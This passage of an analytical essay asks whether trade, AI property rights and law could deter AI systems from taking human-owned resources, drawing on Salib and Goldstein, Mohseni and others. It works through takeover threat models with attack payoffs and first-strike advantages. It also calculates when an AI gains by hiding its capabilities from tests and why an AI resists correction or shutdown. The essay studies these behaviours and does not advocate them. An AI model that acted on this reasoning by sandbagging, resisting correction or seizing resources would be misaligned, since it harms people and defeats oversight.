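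People could also have their own AI adviser. The simplest version only rejects deals that lose money, a check that Liang and Xu consider necessary for weaker models. It would stop the shopkeeper from paying 95 dollars for a report worth 90, but not from paying 89. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic level of agent service, or to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Certifying bargaining ability would be difficult, since Alibaba's best model did so badly as a seller despite being highly capable.

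An adviser's work is also a credence good. The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study were getting advice from an AI that secretly worked for somebody else. The shopkeeper can reduce this risk by paying a flat fee, refusing advisers that take commissions, and asking a second adviser from a different company, though the two may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. It also helps to know what an adviser is trying to achieve. When Erlei let human experts delegate their work to an AI and choose its objective, customers did much better if they could see the expert's choice. The gains disappeared when experts could hide it. Somebody would therefore have to confirm that an adviser followed the objective it disclosed.

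The shopkeeper would also have to tell her adviser what she wants. This is easy if she wants a sound report for under 75 dollars, but much harder if she wants to know whether to let an AI take over her business. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it difficult to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them. If she doesn't know what would be good for her, a loyal adviser would have to decide for her, and she might be unable to judge whether it had decided well.

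## Could repeated trade be worth more to an AI than taking what people own?

A loyal adviser can help the shopkeeper choose between an AI's offers, but the AI will stop making them if it would do better to take her shop. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the strongest case that an AI would often do better to keep trading. They propose giving AIs capable of long-term planning the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them, as companies already can. These rights are meant to keep people safe by making peaceful trade worth more to such an AI than overpowering them. Assadi's case for AI property instead relies on AIs wanting to keep everyone's ownership secure.

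### Why both sides might attack

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company will want to retrain it or replace it with a better match. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the courts would take the company's side, which gives the AI a reason to disable people in general and not just the company.

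Salib and Goldstein simplify this into a game between two players, people and AIs. Each can leave the other alone or try to disable it permanently. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs get more by attacking, whatever people do. If people leave them alone, attacking gets them 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if people attack, it gets them 1,000 instead of nothing. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

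People could instead promise not to delete AIs, while still making them work mostly for human ends. Suppose this leaves people with 3,500 and AIs with 1,500. The AIs then obey, because fighting back would get them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise could work. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obeying as good as fighting, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. If they did leave AIs alone, the AIs would attack. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that leaves people worse off the more fully they keep it.

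The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other. If the AIs broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it, and perhaps no people would be left to bring a case.

### Many small bargains

A court can enforce a smaller contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without courts, a trader who cheated an honest partner would get 5. If the partner could sue, the cheater would end up with only 2, so both sides would keep their word.

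A successful attack earns 5,000, compared with 3 from a single trade, but it can happen only once. Trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001. The article's appendix gives a three-round version in which trade earns each side 4 per round, or 12 if they trade to the end. A one-sided attack earns the attacker 10, and if both sides attack, each gets 2.

These totals count a gain in the distant future as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but sometimes no number of exchanges is enough. With a discount factor of d from one exchange to the next, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − d). That is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.99, trading forever is worth 300.

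How hard 0.9994 is to meet depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade once a day, it equals a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, which many businesses would meet. If they trade once a month, it equals about 0.993 a year, which few would meet.

The three-round example also depends on the assumption that an AI that trades for a while and then attacks loses everything it earned from trade and ends with 10 in total. If it could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18, compared with 12 for staying peaceful. A war might destroy some of its earlier gains, but not the computing time it had already used. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires trade with no known end.

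A more serious problem is that the prize for attacking is a fixed sum, whereas much of what people own would produce something every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI earns 3 a round by trading with people but could earn 4 by running their land, factories and power stations itself. With a discount factor of 0.9994, the extra 1 a round has a present value of about 1,667, so the AI attacks unless it expects to lose more than that in a war. As with the nutmeg groves, a more patient AI has more reason to seize what people own.

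An AI that looks far ahead will therefore prefer trade only if people add more to its income than it could get by taking their property and using it without them. Salib and Goldstein think human work could add that much for a long time, even if AIs become better than people at every job.

### Why hire somebody slower?

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Salib explained the reason with the example of a tax lawyer who earns 2,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge 300 dollars. Half an hour of the lawyer's time is worth 1,000 dollars, so she gains 700 dollars by paying the accountant, even though she is better at the job. The accountant gains too, provided she couldn't have earned more than 300 dollars in that hour doing something else. Economists say the accountant has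 a comparative advantage in tax returns, because she gives up less than the lawyer does by spending time on them.

An AI that can copy itself may never be short of time, but it may still be short of computer chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose main goal is to find prime numbers, which never run out. It can't look for primes with chips it is using to control a maintenance robot. It might do better to have people look after its machines in exchange for something it can produce easily, perhaps a vaccine formula.

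The bargain works because people don't need those chips to live. If the AI were short of energy instead, the people it hired would use up energy it wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Even an AI that is short of chips won't pay more for a person's work than the chip time that work saves is worth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a job takes a person an hour and that people need $5 an hour to live.

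| | Value of an hour of chip time | Chip time the job would take | Most the AI would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $60 | 10 minutes | $10 |
| AI becomes ten times better at its main work | $600 | 10 minutes | $100 |
| AI becomes ten times better at both | $600 | 1 minute | $10 |
| AI becomes ten times better at the person's job only | $60 | 1 minute | $1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that human work can become more valuable to an AI as the AI improves. The second row shows how this could happen. The last row shows how it could fail. The person still has a comparative advantage there, and the AI still gains by hiring her for anything under a dollar, but a dollar isn't enough for her to live on.

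People might also earn much less than the most an AI would pay, because they would compete with one another for jobs. Salib agreed with Filan that wages could fall below what people need to survive. Filan also pointed out that a very advanced AI might find explaining a job to a person too much trouble. In the first row, if explaining the job took ten minutes of chip time, the AI would gain nothing by hiring anyone, however little it paid.

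Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade when they give up different amounts to do the same work, but the gains may be small, and the weaker party's share may not be enough to live on. The argument also assumes that the stronger party can't take what the weaker one has. A lawyer deciding whether to hire an accountant compares the fee with the value of her own time, and seizing the accountant's house isn't among her choices. If an AI could gain 5 dollars an hour from a person's work but 8 dollars an hour from the land and electricity she uses, it would have a reason to get rid of her even though hiring her would be profitable.

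### What war would cost

The losses from fighting might still deter an AI from taking what people own. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and AIs are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

If the AIs become strong enough to win nine times in ten, they can expect 72 per cent from a war and people can expect 8. Both sides still do better by agreeing, but people may have to settle for only slightly more than 8 per cent. As with the settlers who wanted a tribe's land, greater strength lets one side offer less for peace but doesn't make war inevitable. By this argument, people have some protection against violent seizure, but much less against bad terms.

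People could get better terms from AIs by making a war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would probably hurt AIs more than people. If a war would destroy half of all resources, AIs with a 90 per cent chance of winning could expect to end up with only 45 per cent of the original total, so people could demand up to 55 per cent in a peaceful deal. But the threat would not restrain an AI that could disable the system first.

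There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But this evidence comes from human groups, none of which could replace the other's people with copies of its own. And about a century of trade did not prevent the conquest of Bengal.

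Salib gave Filan an example with a much wider gap in power. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but finds it cheaper to buy Guatemalan coffee. Guatemala's history complicates the example, because in 1954 the CIA organised the armed overthrow of its elected government, which had been taking unused land from an American fruit company. Guatemala remained independent and kept trading after the coup.

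### Trade needs trust on both sides

Even if trade is worth more than conquest, war can still break out because each side fears that the other will attack. Let V be the value of trading indefinitely, and let p be the chance, in one side's view, that the other will trade peacefully. With the payoffs from the first game, trading is the better choice if

p × V > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

If V is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other won't attack. If V is 6,000, it has to be more than 50 per cent sure, and if V is 14,000, more than 10 per cent. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than a successful attack before nervous players will risk it. In the appendix's three-round example, trading and attacking have the same expected payoff if each side thinks there is an even chance that the other will attack, although Salib and Goldstein describe trade as the less risky choice.

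They argue that people could build trust by giving AIs rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be a threat. Because people could keep everything such AIs produce, agreeing to share it would be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that people meant to trade. This would make AIs trust people more, but people would still need a reason to trust AIs.

### Could reputation do this without courts?

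Filan asked Salib why AIs and people would need contract law if they could rely on reputation. Most purchases are worth less than a lawsuit would cost. Filan's phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and pursuing the matter there would have cost more than the phone was worth. A customer whose airline doesn't provide the flight she paid for can complain publicly, and the airline has a reason to care.

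Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but thought that reputation depends on courts. Someone who buys a 6,000-dollar home battery from a stranger on Amazon relies on the seller's ratings, and also on being able to sue if the battery never arrives. An AI currently can't sue. If its owner emptied its digital wallet, the law would treat the money as the owner's. Salib said that reputation can support trade by itself mainly in small, close communities, where the same people deal with one another repeatedly.

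The rights would help the shopkeeper in a different way, because a court could fine an AI that has its own money. The fine would work much like a stake, provided the court could collect it.

The best-known evidence that people can manage without the law comes from *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986), a study of how landowners in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. It later became part of the book *Order Without Law*. The owner of a stray animal had to pay for any damage it did in some parts of the county, but usually not in others. The landowners took little notice of the difference, and nearly all of them thought that people should control their own animals wherever they lived. They telephoned one another about strays, put up with small losses and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man who lost 300 to 500 dollars' worth of hay to a neighbour's cattle turned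 down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

Owners who let their animals roam faced gossip, then threats, and sometimes had their cattle killed. Ellickson found that in most years nobody in the county sued for damage by stray livestock. According to *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of his book, Ellickson's central thesis is that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that maximise their members' welfare. If so, people and AIs that dealt with each other often enough might not need contract law either.

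But the system failed with one of the county's large ranchers, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis didn't care what the neighbours thought. They complained to the county cattlemen's association, hoping he would care about his reputation among other ranchers, but he didn't. Some of them then campaigned unsuccessfully for a change in the law that would have made him liable for his strays. One neighbour, Doug Heinz, sued him for 750 dollars, and Ellis responded with a claim for more than 11,000. They settled for 400 dollars, including Heinz's legal fees, and Ellis's insurance company paid.

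Yngvesson notes in *Beastly Neighbors* that Ellickson's theory requires that members of the group share power widely, get news easily and be able to punish one another, and that outside rules already protect their basic rights. Yngvesson doubts that the whole county met these conditions. Newer residents with small plots had fewer allies than the ranchers and weaker ties to local officials. People there also used petitions and lawsuits in dealing with one another, so describing their cooperation as beyond the reach of the law is misleading.

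The condition about basic rights matters most for seizure. Shasta County's landowners could safely ignore the law on stray cows because the law already stopped their neighbours from taking their land. Ellickson's evidence supports relying on reputation to prevent small wrongs between neighbours who need one another, but it is little help in judging whether reputation would restrain someone able to take everything. An AI with millions of customers and little need for any of them would be in a position more like Frank Ellis's than like that of the neighbours who lent each other pasture.

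### The AIs that this case leaves out

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate" power, which people can't reliably control but which would run a real risk by attacking and still have something to gain from trade. This category could include AIs far more intelligent than any person. It excludes AIs so capable that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider giving rights to are this capable.

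Rights might also help a moderately powerful AI become far stronger, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI might have to disclose how it uses its computing power and get human approval before improving its own abilities. Penalties would have to reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because the violation might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely or a general right to privacy.

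Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs rights is worth the risk because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway, so the worst that rights can do is delay the war and make it harder for people to win. That reasoning depends on the first game describing the situation correctly. They acknowledge that relations between people and AIs might take another form, in which attacking isn't always the best choice. If an AI without rights would have left people alone, giving it property could make it more dangerous without preventing a war.

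## What happens when AI no longer needs what people supply?

Giving AIs rights can keep the peace only while they gain something from dealing with people. Salib and Goldstein point out that if human work became worthless to an AI, the AI might still buy people's land or minerals, but only until it had bought all it wanted. Mohseni uses a model to calculate how much an AI must need people for them to stay as well off as they were before AI.

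### How much need is enough?

In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The AI doesn't care about people, so it gives them resources only if it gains by doing so. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- θ here is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could still produce if people stopped cooperating. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
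- γ is the cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- s here is how many times more productive AI makes resources in people's hands.
- x is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before AI.

People had all the resources before AI. If AI makes those resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to have as much as they did before. In general, if AI makes resources s times as productive, the share people need is x = 1/s.

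Suppose the AI could produce 100 if it had every resource and people's full cooperation. If it leaves people the share x, it produces 100(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it keeps everything but can produce only 100θ alone, and people do damage worth 100γ. It therefore prefers the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which means

x < 1 − θ + γ.

The right side is people's leverage, which is the sum of what the AI would lose without their cooperation (1 − θ) and the harm they could do to it. The table shows the effect of the first term when people can do the AI no harm.

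| AI's independence, θ | Most it would leave people | Enough if s = 5 (20% needed)? | Enough if s = 50 (2% needed)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20% | No, the AI would gain nothing | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10% | No | Yes |
| 1 | Nothing | No | No |

The quantity 1 − θ plays the same role as the value of future trade does in the shopkeeper's condition. When it reaches zero, the AI loses nothing if people refuse to deal with it, so even a very patient AI won't keep a promise to retain their business.

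With s = 5, people facing a fully independent AI need γ to be more than 0.2. If they could destroy 30 units of its output, γ would be 0.3 against an AI that produces 100 units, which is enough, but only 0.03 against one that produces 1,000. People would have to be able to do more harm as the AI grew, or learn to live well on a much smaller share.

If only the threat of damage restrains an AI, it would be better off if people didn't exist, so it has good reason to look for a way to disarm them. People would also have to maintain the threat, which could be very expensive. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, a study of why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off, Powell (2006) notes that a state may go to war because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it.

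Mohseni also includes a minimum share that keeps human workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If people receive less than this, the AI produces no more than it would alone. If the minimum were 30 per cent and people needed only 20 per cent to match their old standard of living, a deal would still have to give them at least 30 per cent. With γ at zero, trade would then fail once θ reached 0.7 instead of 0.8.

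### When the AI needs people but pays them little

The limit is the most an AI would agree to give people, and the AI may give them much less. Suppose it can produce nothing without people but can hold out much longer than they can in a dispute, which gives it nearly all the bargaining power. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half the welfare they had before AI, the AI offers them just enough to match that, unless it has to give them more to keep them productive.

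Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is now the share they actually get, so each extra resource adds less than the one before. With s = 5, a share of about 7.6 per cent gives people half their old welfare. The AI could give them the 20 per cent they need to keep their old welfare and still do far better than it would alone, but it doesn't have to. The weavers of Bengal were in much the same position when the English East India Company needed their cloth and they had no other buyer.

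Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of assumptions. With γ at zero, some division of resources could have left both sides better off in 62 per cent of them, but people ended up better off than before AI in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges of values used in the runs, so they aren't forecasts. They do suggest that how people fare depends on how resources are divided as well as on whether AI needs people. In one illustrative path, people fall below their old standard of living when the AI can produce about a third of its output alone, although a deal that kept them above that standard would have remained possible until the AI could produce two-thirds alone.

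People can also lose their leverage by competing with one another. Suppose an AI would pay up to 100 to have a chip factory run, and either of two towns could run it. Each town needs 20 to be as well off as it was before AI, but would have only 12 without the work. If one asks for 60, the other can ask for 59, and they undercut each other until the price falls to 12, which leaves both worse off than before AI. The AI still needs a town just as much, but it doesn't need either one in particular, just as the ruler with ten merchants could do without any one of them.

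Competition among AIs would help, because rivals would offer more for people's cooperation. But no AI would offer more than that cooperation was worth to it, so people's share could rise only to 1 − θ. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single buyer instead of competing.

The towns could keep their leverage by agreeing not to undercut each other. Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips, has similar leverage, but this may not help everyone else. In one of Mohseni's examples, a twentieth of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays above its old standard of living until the AI is about 92 per cent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people. The rest fall below their old standard much earlier unless the AI cares a good deal about people. The gap arises because the example assumes that the rest have less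 bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. These assumptions seem reasonable, since people who can easily replace one another usually bargain badly.

### When both sides can see the end coming

The prospect of useful trade ending can cause trouble long before it ends. Suppose the shopkeeper and her agent both know that the agent will have no use for her business after December. In December it has no future sales to protect, so it will fake that month's report, and she won't buy one. November is then the last month they could trade, so the agent has no reason to be honest in November either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier month, so they never trade at all.

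An uncertain end does less damage than a known one. If the agent values next month's dollar at 95 cents, it stays honest as long as the chance that it will stop needing the person it trades with is less than about 10 per cent a month. But that chance may grow as the agent improves. If both of them can see that it will pass 10 per cent next spring and stay above it, they know that honest trade can't continue after that. Spring then works like a known final date, and honest trade breaks down before it too, even though neither of them knows when the agent will stop needing her.

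Salib conceded to Filan that if everyone can predict that trade between people and AIs will stop being worthwhile in the near future, they can also predict a conflict at that point, and would probably start it now. Salib mentioned not looking into the question and hoping that AIs don't work it out either, but on balance thought it better to know more. Ignorance would be a poor defence against an AI that was better than people at forecasting, because it could foresee the end of worthwhile trade first and choose when to act.

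A side that is growing weaker may want to fight even if many good years of trade remain, because the rising side can't be trusted to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Powell builds on the political scientist James Fearon, who studied why a declining state might attack a rising one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people and an AI share an income of 100 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, all current and future income is worth 1,000 today. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest. Each side now has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 400 to each. Next year the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent. It could then expect 72 a year from a war, so it would accept no less in a deal, and people would get at most 28.

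| What people do | Most it is worth to them today |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 400 |
| Wait, and take all of this year's income | 100 + 252 = 352 |

People attack even if the AI offers them everything it has this year, because they know that by next year it could demand 72. The war wastes 200, and both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to give people 45 a year forever, which would be worth 450 to them and leave the AI with 550.

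Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the amount the rising side could get by force grows by more than a war would waste. Here, fighting next year would bring the AI 720, which is worth 648 today, or 248 more than fighting now. The war would waste only 200, so no promise the AI could be trusted to keep would prevent it. If the AI's chance of winning rose by only 5 percentage points a year, the two sides could reach a peaceful deal each year. But people would give up a little more each time, and after eight years they would be on the same poor terms, with at most 28 of the 100.

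Concessions can shift the balance of power. Fearon showed that the two sides still need not fight if each small concession only slightly changes each side's chance of winning. War becomes likely when one more concession would change those chances sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might. For people dealing with an AI, giving up control of the factories that make advanced chips could be such a concession.

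A first-strike advantage is dangerous for the same reason, since a side that waits gives it to the other. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and both sides are very patient, they fight when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. AIs can act much faster than people, so the advantage might be large.

These models leave out much of what makes real governments hesitate. Filan brought up the Cold War, when the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union early. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and could foresee that the Soviet Union would get them, but it didn't attack. A country that expects to lose power has a motive for war but may still decide against it.

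People may also be able to stop AI from becoming more capable, which is a gentler option than war. Mohseni considers a case where people choose between keeping the present arrangement and letting AI become stronger before the two sides bargain again. Suppose people now get 60 a year and the AI gets 40. A stronger AI would raise the total to 1,000 but leave people with only 50, so they halt its development. If people could be sure of getting 100 of the 1,000, both sides would prefer to let development continue.

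A kinder AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In one set of Mohseni's calculations, when the AI gave no weight to people's welfare, people called a halt that hurt both sides in 65 per cent of the future situations considered. When the AI gave their welfare 80 per cent of the weight in its decisions, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the kinder AI had given them a better deal at the start and they had more to lose. These halts disappeared only when the AI gave almost all the weight to people's welfare.

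A binding promise would also avoid such halts, but it would have to constrain an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced the promise. People would get the best terms by arranging the promise while they could still refuse to continue. Salib told Filan that an AI might accept rules that slow AI progress in return for its rights, if it preferred a smaller, safer gain to gambling on winning a war.

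### Would people know when to stop?

If people plan to halt AI once it becomes dangerous, a capable AI has a reason to look harmless. Suppose it gains 100 if people let it continue and nothing if they halt it. Hiding its abilities lowers its payoff by 20, and tests catch it 70 per cent of the time when it does. Hiding therefore gives it an expected payoff of 10 (30 per cent of 100, minus 20), while showing its abilities gives it nothing, so it hides. Showing them would be the better choice only if tests caught it more than 80 per cent of the time.

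In Mohseni's model, this reasoning applies to AIs whether or not they care about people, because both kinds aim to keep running. Capability tests then fail to reveal which AIs are capable, and people learn nothing about an AI's values by catching it hiding its capability. The result holds only if capable AIs are rare enough that people let an apparently weak one keep running. Mohseni cites evidence that language models can already underperform on such tests when researchers induce them to.

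The assumption that every AI values its own continuation is questionable. An AI that cared more about letting people decide than about continuing to run would reveal its abilities even if it expected people to shut it down. If developers could train AIs to be like this, hiding an ability would be a warning sign after all.

Mohseni recommends that people not base a halt on capability alone, but also track how much of the labor, chips and power AI uses still depends on people. This dependence should be harder to disguise than a test score, at least while people run the factories and power stations. Tracking it would also measure θ more directly, since a very capable AI may still need people to repair its cooling system.

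### Could people be safe with nothing to sell?

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't harm it, only its own goals give it a reason to leave them anything. Mohseni calculates how much weight it would have to put on their welfare, compared with its other goals, for them to be as well off as before. With s = 5, the minimum weight is as follows.

| What the AI can produce from all resources | Least weight on people's welfare |
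|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

The percentages rise towards 100 whatever units we use to measure each side's welfare, although their exact values depend on the units. They rise because a more capable AI gives up more of what it wants with every acre it leaves to people. This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so it always has a valuable use for more land. An AI that wanted a limited number of things would lose much less by leaving land to people.

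In the 16,384 combinations, an AI with insatiable goals had to care about people almost perfectly in 42 per cent of cases. When the value of its goals didn't grow with its capability, it never had to care that much. With either kind of goal, trade alone kept people above their old standard of living in the same 37 per cent of cases, because an AI with modest goals gives up less by being generous, but people have nothing more to sell it.

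An AI with limited goals would have less reason to trade with people, but also less reason to harm them. For example, if Salib and Goldstein's prime-hunting AI had found all the primes it wanted, it would have little reason to hire people or take their land.

People may also want to be able to correct an AI, but even an AI with limited goals has a reason to resist this. In Mohseni's model, the more effective people's control is, the more the AI has to care about them before it will accept it. Suppose having this control counts for a fifth of people's welfare, and with full control they would correct the AI half the time. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then need to put up to 71 per cent of its weight on their welfare before it accepted. If they would correct it only a tenth of the time, 33 per cent would be enough.

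Economic growth might greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. Mohseni replies that an indifferent AI still loses something by leaving them anything, so it has no reason to do so once it needs nobody and fears nobody. That is true once an AI reaches that point, but growth could matter a great deal before then. If s were 1,000, people would need only a thousandth of all resources. An AI that was 99 per cent independent could leave them ten times that and still gain by trading with them. Needing a small share of resources and being slightly useful could therefore protect people together where neither would alone, provided the AI didn't have nearly all the bargaining power.

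People need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far. The minimum share that keeps them productive may also fall more slowly than an AI's dependence on them.

An AI that no longer needed people might leave them alone. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) accepts that people would become easier to harm as they lost influence, but argues that AIs would also have less reason to harm them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in anyone's way today, so almost nobody has a reason to attack them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have one.

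This deals with the danger of being an obstacle, but an AI may also want what people have. The hunters of Tasmania had no influence over British politics, and they lost their land because it was good for sheep. Barnett considers a similar objection, that people clear forests without meaning any harm to the animals that live there. The reply is that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities to keep up. Negotiating treaties and keeping to them didn't save the Cherokee. Enhancement would be a real difference from the Cherokee's case if people could keep up without becoming something they didn't want to be.

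Even a peaceful AI could outbid people for land and power, as Mohseni warns. As long as it respects property, people who own little have the most to fear from its purchases. A farmer who owns her land can sell it for more, while a tenant who lives off her wages has to pay higher rent.

A critic in the comments on Barnett's essay argued that AIs would need fewer resources to wage war over time, while people would have less and less to offer. People's best possible deal would keep getting worse, until AIs offered them only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett replied that even AIs that extorted things from people probably wouldn't leave them worse off than if AIs had never existed, because the AIs would create so much wealth. Barnett thought people could still have a comfortable retirement, but admitted to not having fully defended this view.

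The two partly disagree about whether people's share would shrink faster than the economy grew. If the economy grew a thousandfold, people would have ten times as much as before if they kept 1 per cent of it, but a tenth as much if they kept 0.01 per cent. The critic's argument suggests that nothing would stop the share from falling further once people had no leverage, so a wealthier economy alone isn't much reassurance.

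Horses are a discouraging precedent. According to Mohseni, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The country became much richer, so keeping a horse would have taken a smaller share of its wealth than before. But unlike horses, people can still own land, save money and vote, so they have time to secure other protection before their work loses its value.

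People might also keep finding new things to do for AIs. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to show people what is worth learning through the jobs they offer and the prices they pay, and perhaps to invest in technology that makes people more capable. A more powerful AI might also compete less with people for what they need to live. For instance, an AI short of energy could build fusion reactors, and might then be limited mainly by chips, which people don't need to live. Salib and Goldstein also suggest, more speculatively, that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have a person do certain jobs.

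New work, like comparative advantage, would keep θ below 1. But if that work added 3 per cent to an AI's output and people needed 5 per cent of all resources, trade would still leave them worse off than before AI. The work would also have to be hard for other people to undercut and appear as fast as AIs took over the old kind. Salib and Goldstein worry that people's advantages could expire within years instead of decades, which would leave little time to retrain a workforce. Among other remedies, they propose forbidding AIs to improve at some of the tasks that people still do better. That would preserve people's leverage, but people would lose whatever the improved AIs could have done for them.

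A law like this would need an enforcer, as would laws protecting people's savings and land. Mohseni argues that once people could no longer make an AI comply, the enforcer would have to be another AI, unless the first AI had a constraint built into it. People's safety would then depend on whether the enforcing AI cared about them or had its own reason to punish an AI that robbed them.

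## Would other AIs punish one that robbed people?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still defend their property to protect its own. Assadi's case for AI property rights rests on this possibility. Salib and Goldstein expect peace because AIs will want to trade with people, but Assadi's argument allows for a future where AIs do every job and people live off the land, shares and other assets they own.

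The argument starts with many AIs of different ability that own property under the same laws as people. On AXRP, Assadi imagined three kinds, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. Suppose the C AIs want to rob people, who no longer produce anything. The A AIs know that they too will be obsolete one day and will then have only their savings. If they went along with the robbery, they would help set a rule that the strong may rob the useless. The B AIs have the same reason to object, and so do the C AIs if they expect more capable ones to follow.

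Assadi thinks even an AI that was sure nothing would ever overtake it would hesitate to rob people, because the weaker AIs working for it might strike or demand higher wages. Filan objected that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs.

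Assadi argues that weak owners can be safe by asking why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, about a trillion dollars, when they could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop investing. After the Bolsheviks seized most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, according to figures Assadi gave on AXRP. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone. If AIs robbed only people, that would be closer to the United States taking the Cherokees' land, which didn't make its own citizens doubt that they owned theirs.

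A rough calculation shows how large a risk of later loss would deter AIs from robbing people. Suppose people own a share h of all property, and AIs could take it and divide it in proportion to what they already own. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Suppose the robbery also adds p to the chance that an AI later loses everything. If AIs don't discount the future, the robbery leaves them worse off on average when p is greater than h. If people own 1 per cent of everything, an extra risk of just over 1 percentage point would deter them. If the loss would come 20 years later and AIs have a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the extra risk has to be about 3 percentage points.

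So the fear could be quite small and still protect people, provided that robbing them really made AIs less safe. But an AI that would rather the robbery didn't happen may still not use its own resources to stop it. If each of a thousand AIs would lose 1 unit of resources from the robbery, and stopping it would take 50 units, they would gain by sharing the 50, but none would use that much alone.

### Law instead of shared values

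A legal system is one way to share that burden. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued that people should want capable robots that obey the law, and shouldn't worry much about what else the robots want. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell there, so she mostly needs the locals to respect her property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on what they own if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. His follow-up, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, adds that robots should gain power gradually and respect this law at every step. He argues that they would then have no more reason to exterminate people than we have to exterminate everyone over 100.

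In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, an AI researcher, explains how such a law might hold. Everyone in a large group commits to siding with whoever is attacked. An AI that wants to rob people then has to recruit others until together they have most of the power. Any AI it approaches can report the plot, and risks punishment for keeping quiet. The plot also becomes harder to hide as it grows.

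Grace also acknowledges that the safety of old people is weak evidence for Hanson's view, because kindness rather than law may protect them, and AIs may not be kind. Criminals and hated minorities are a better test. Grace thinks the law usually leaves these groups better off than they would be without it, but admits to not having looked into this extensively.

### Could AIs agree to rob only people?

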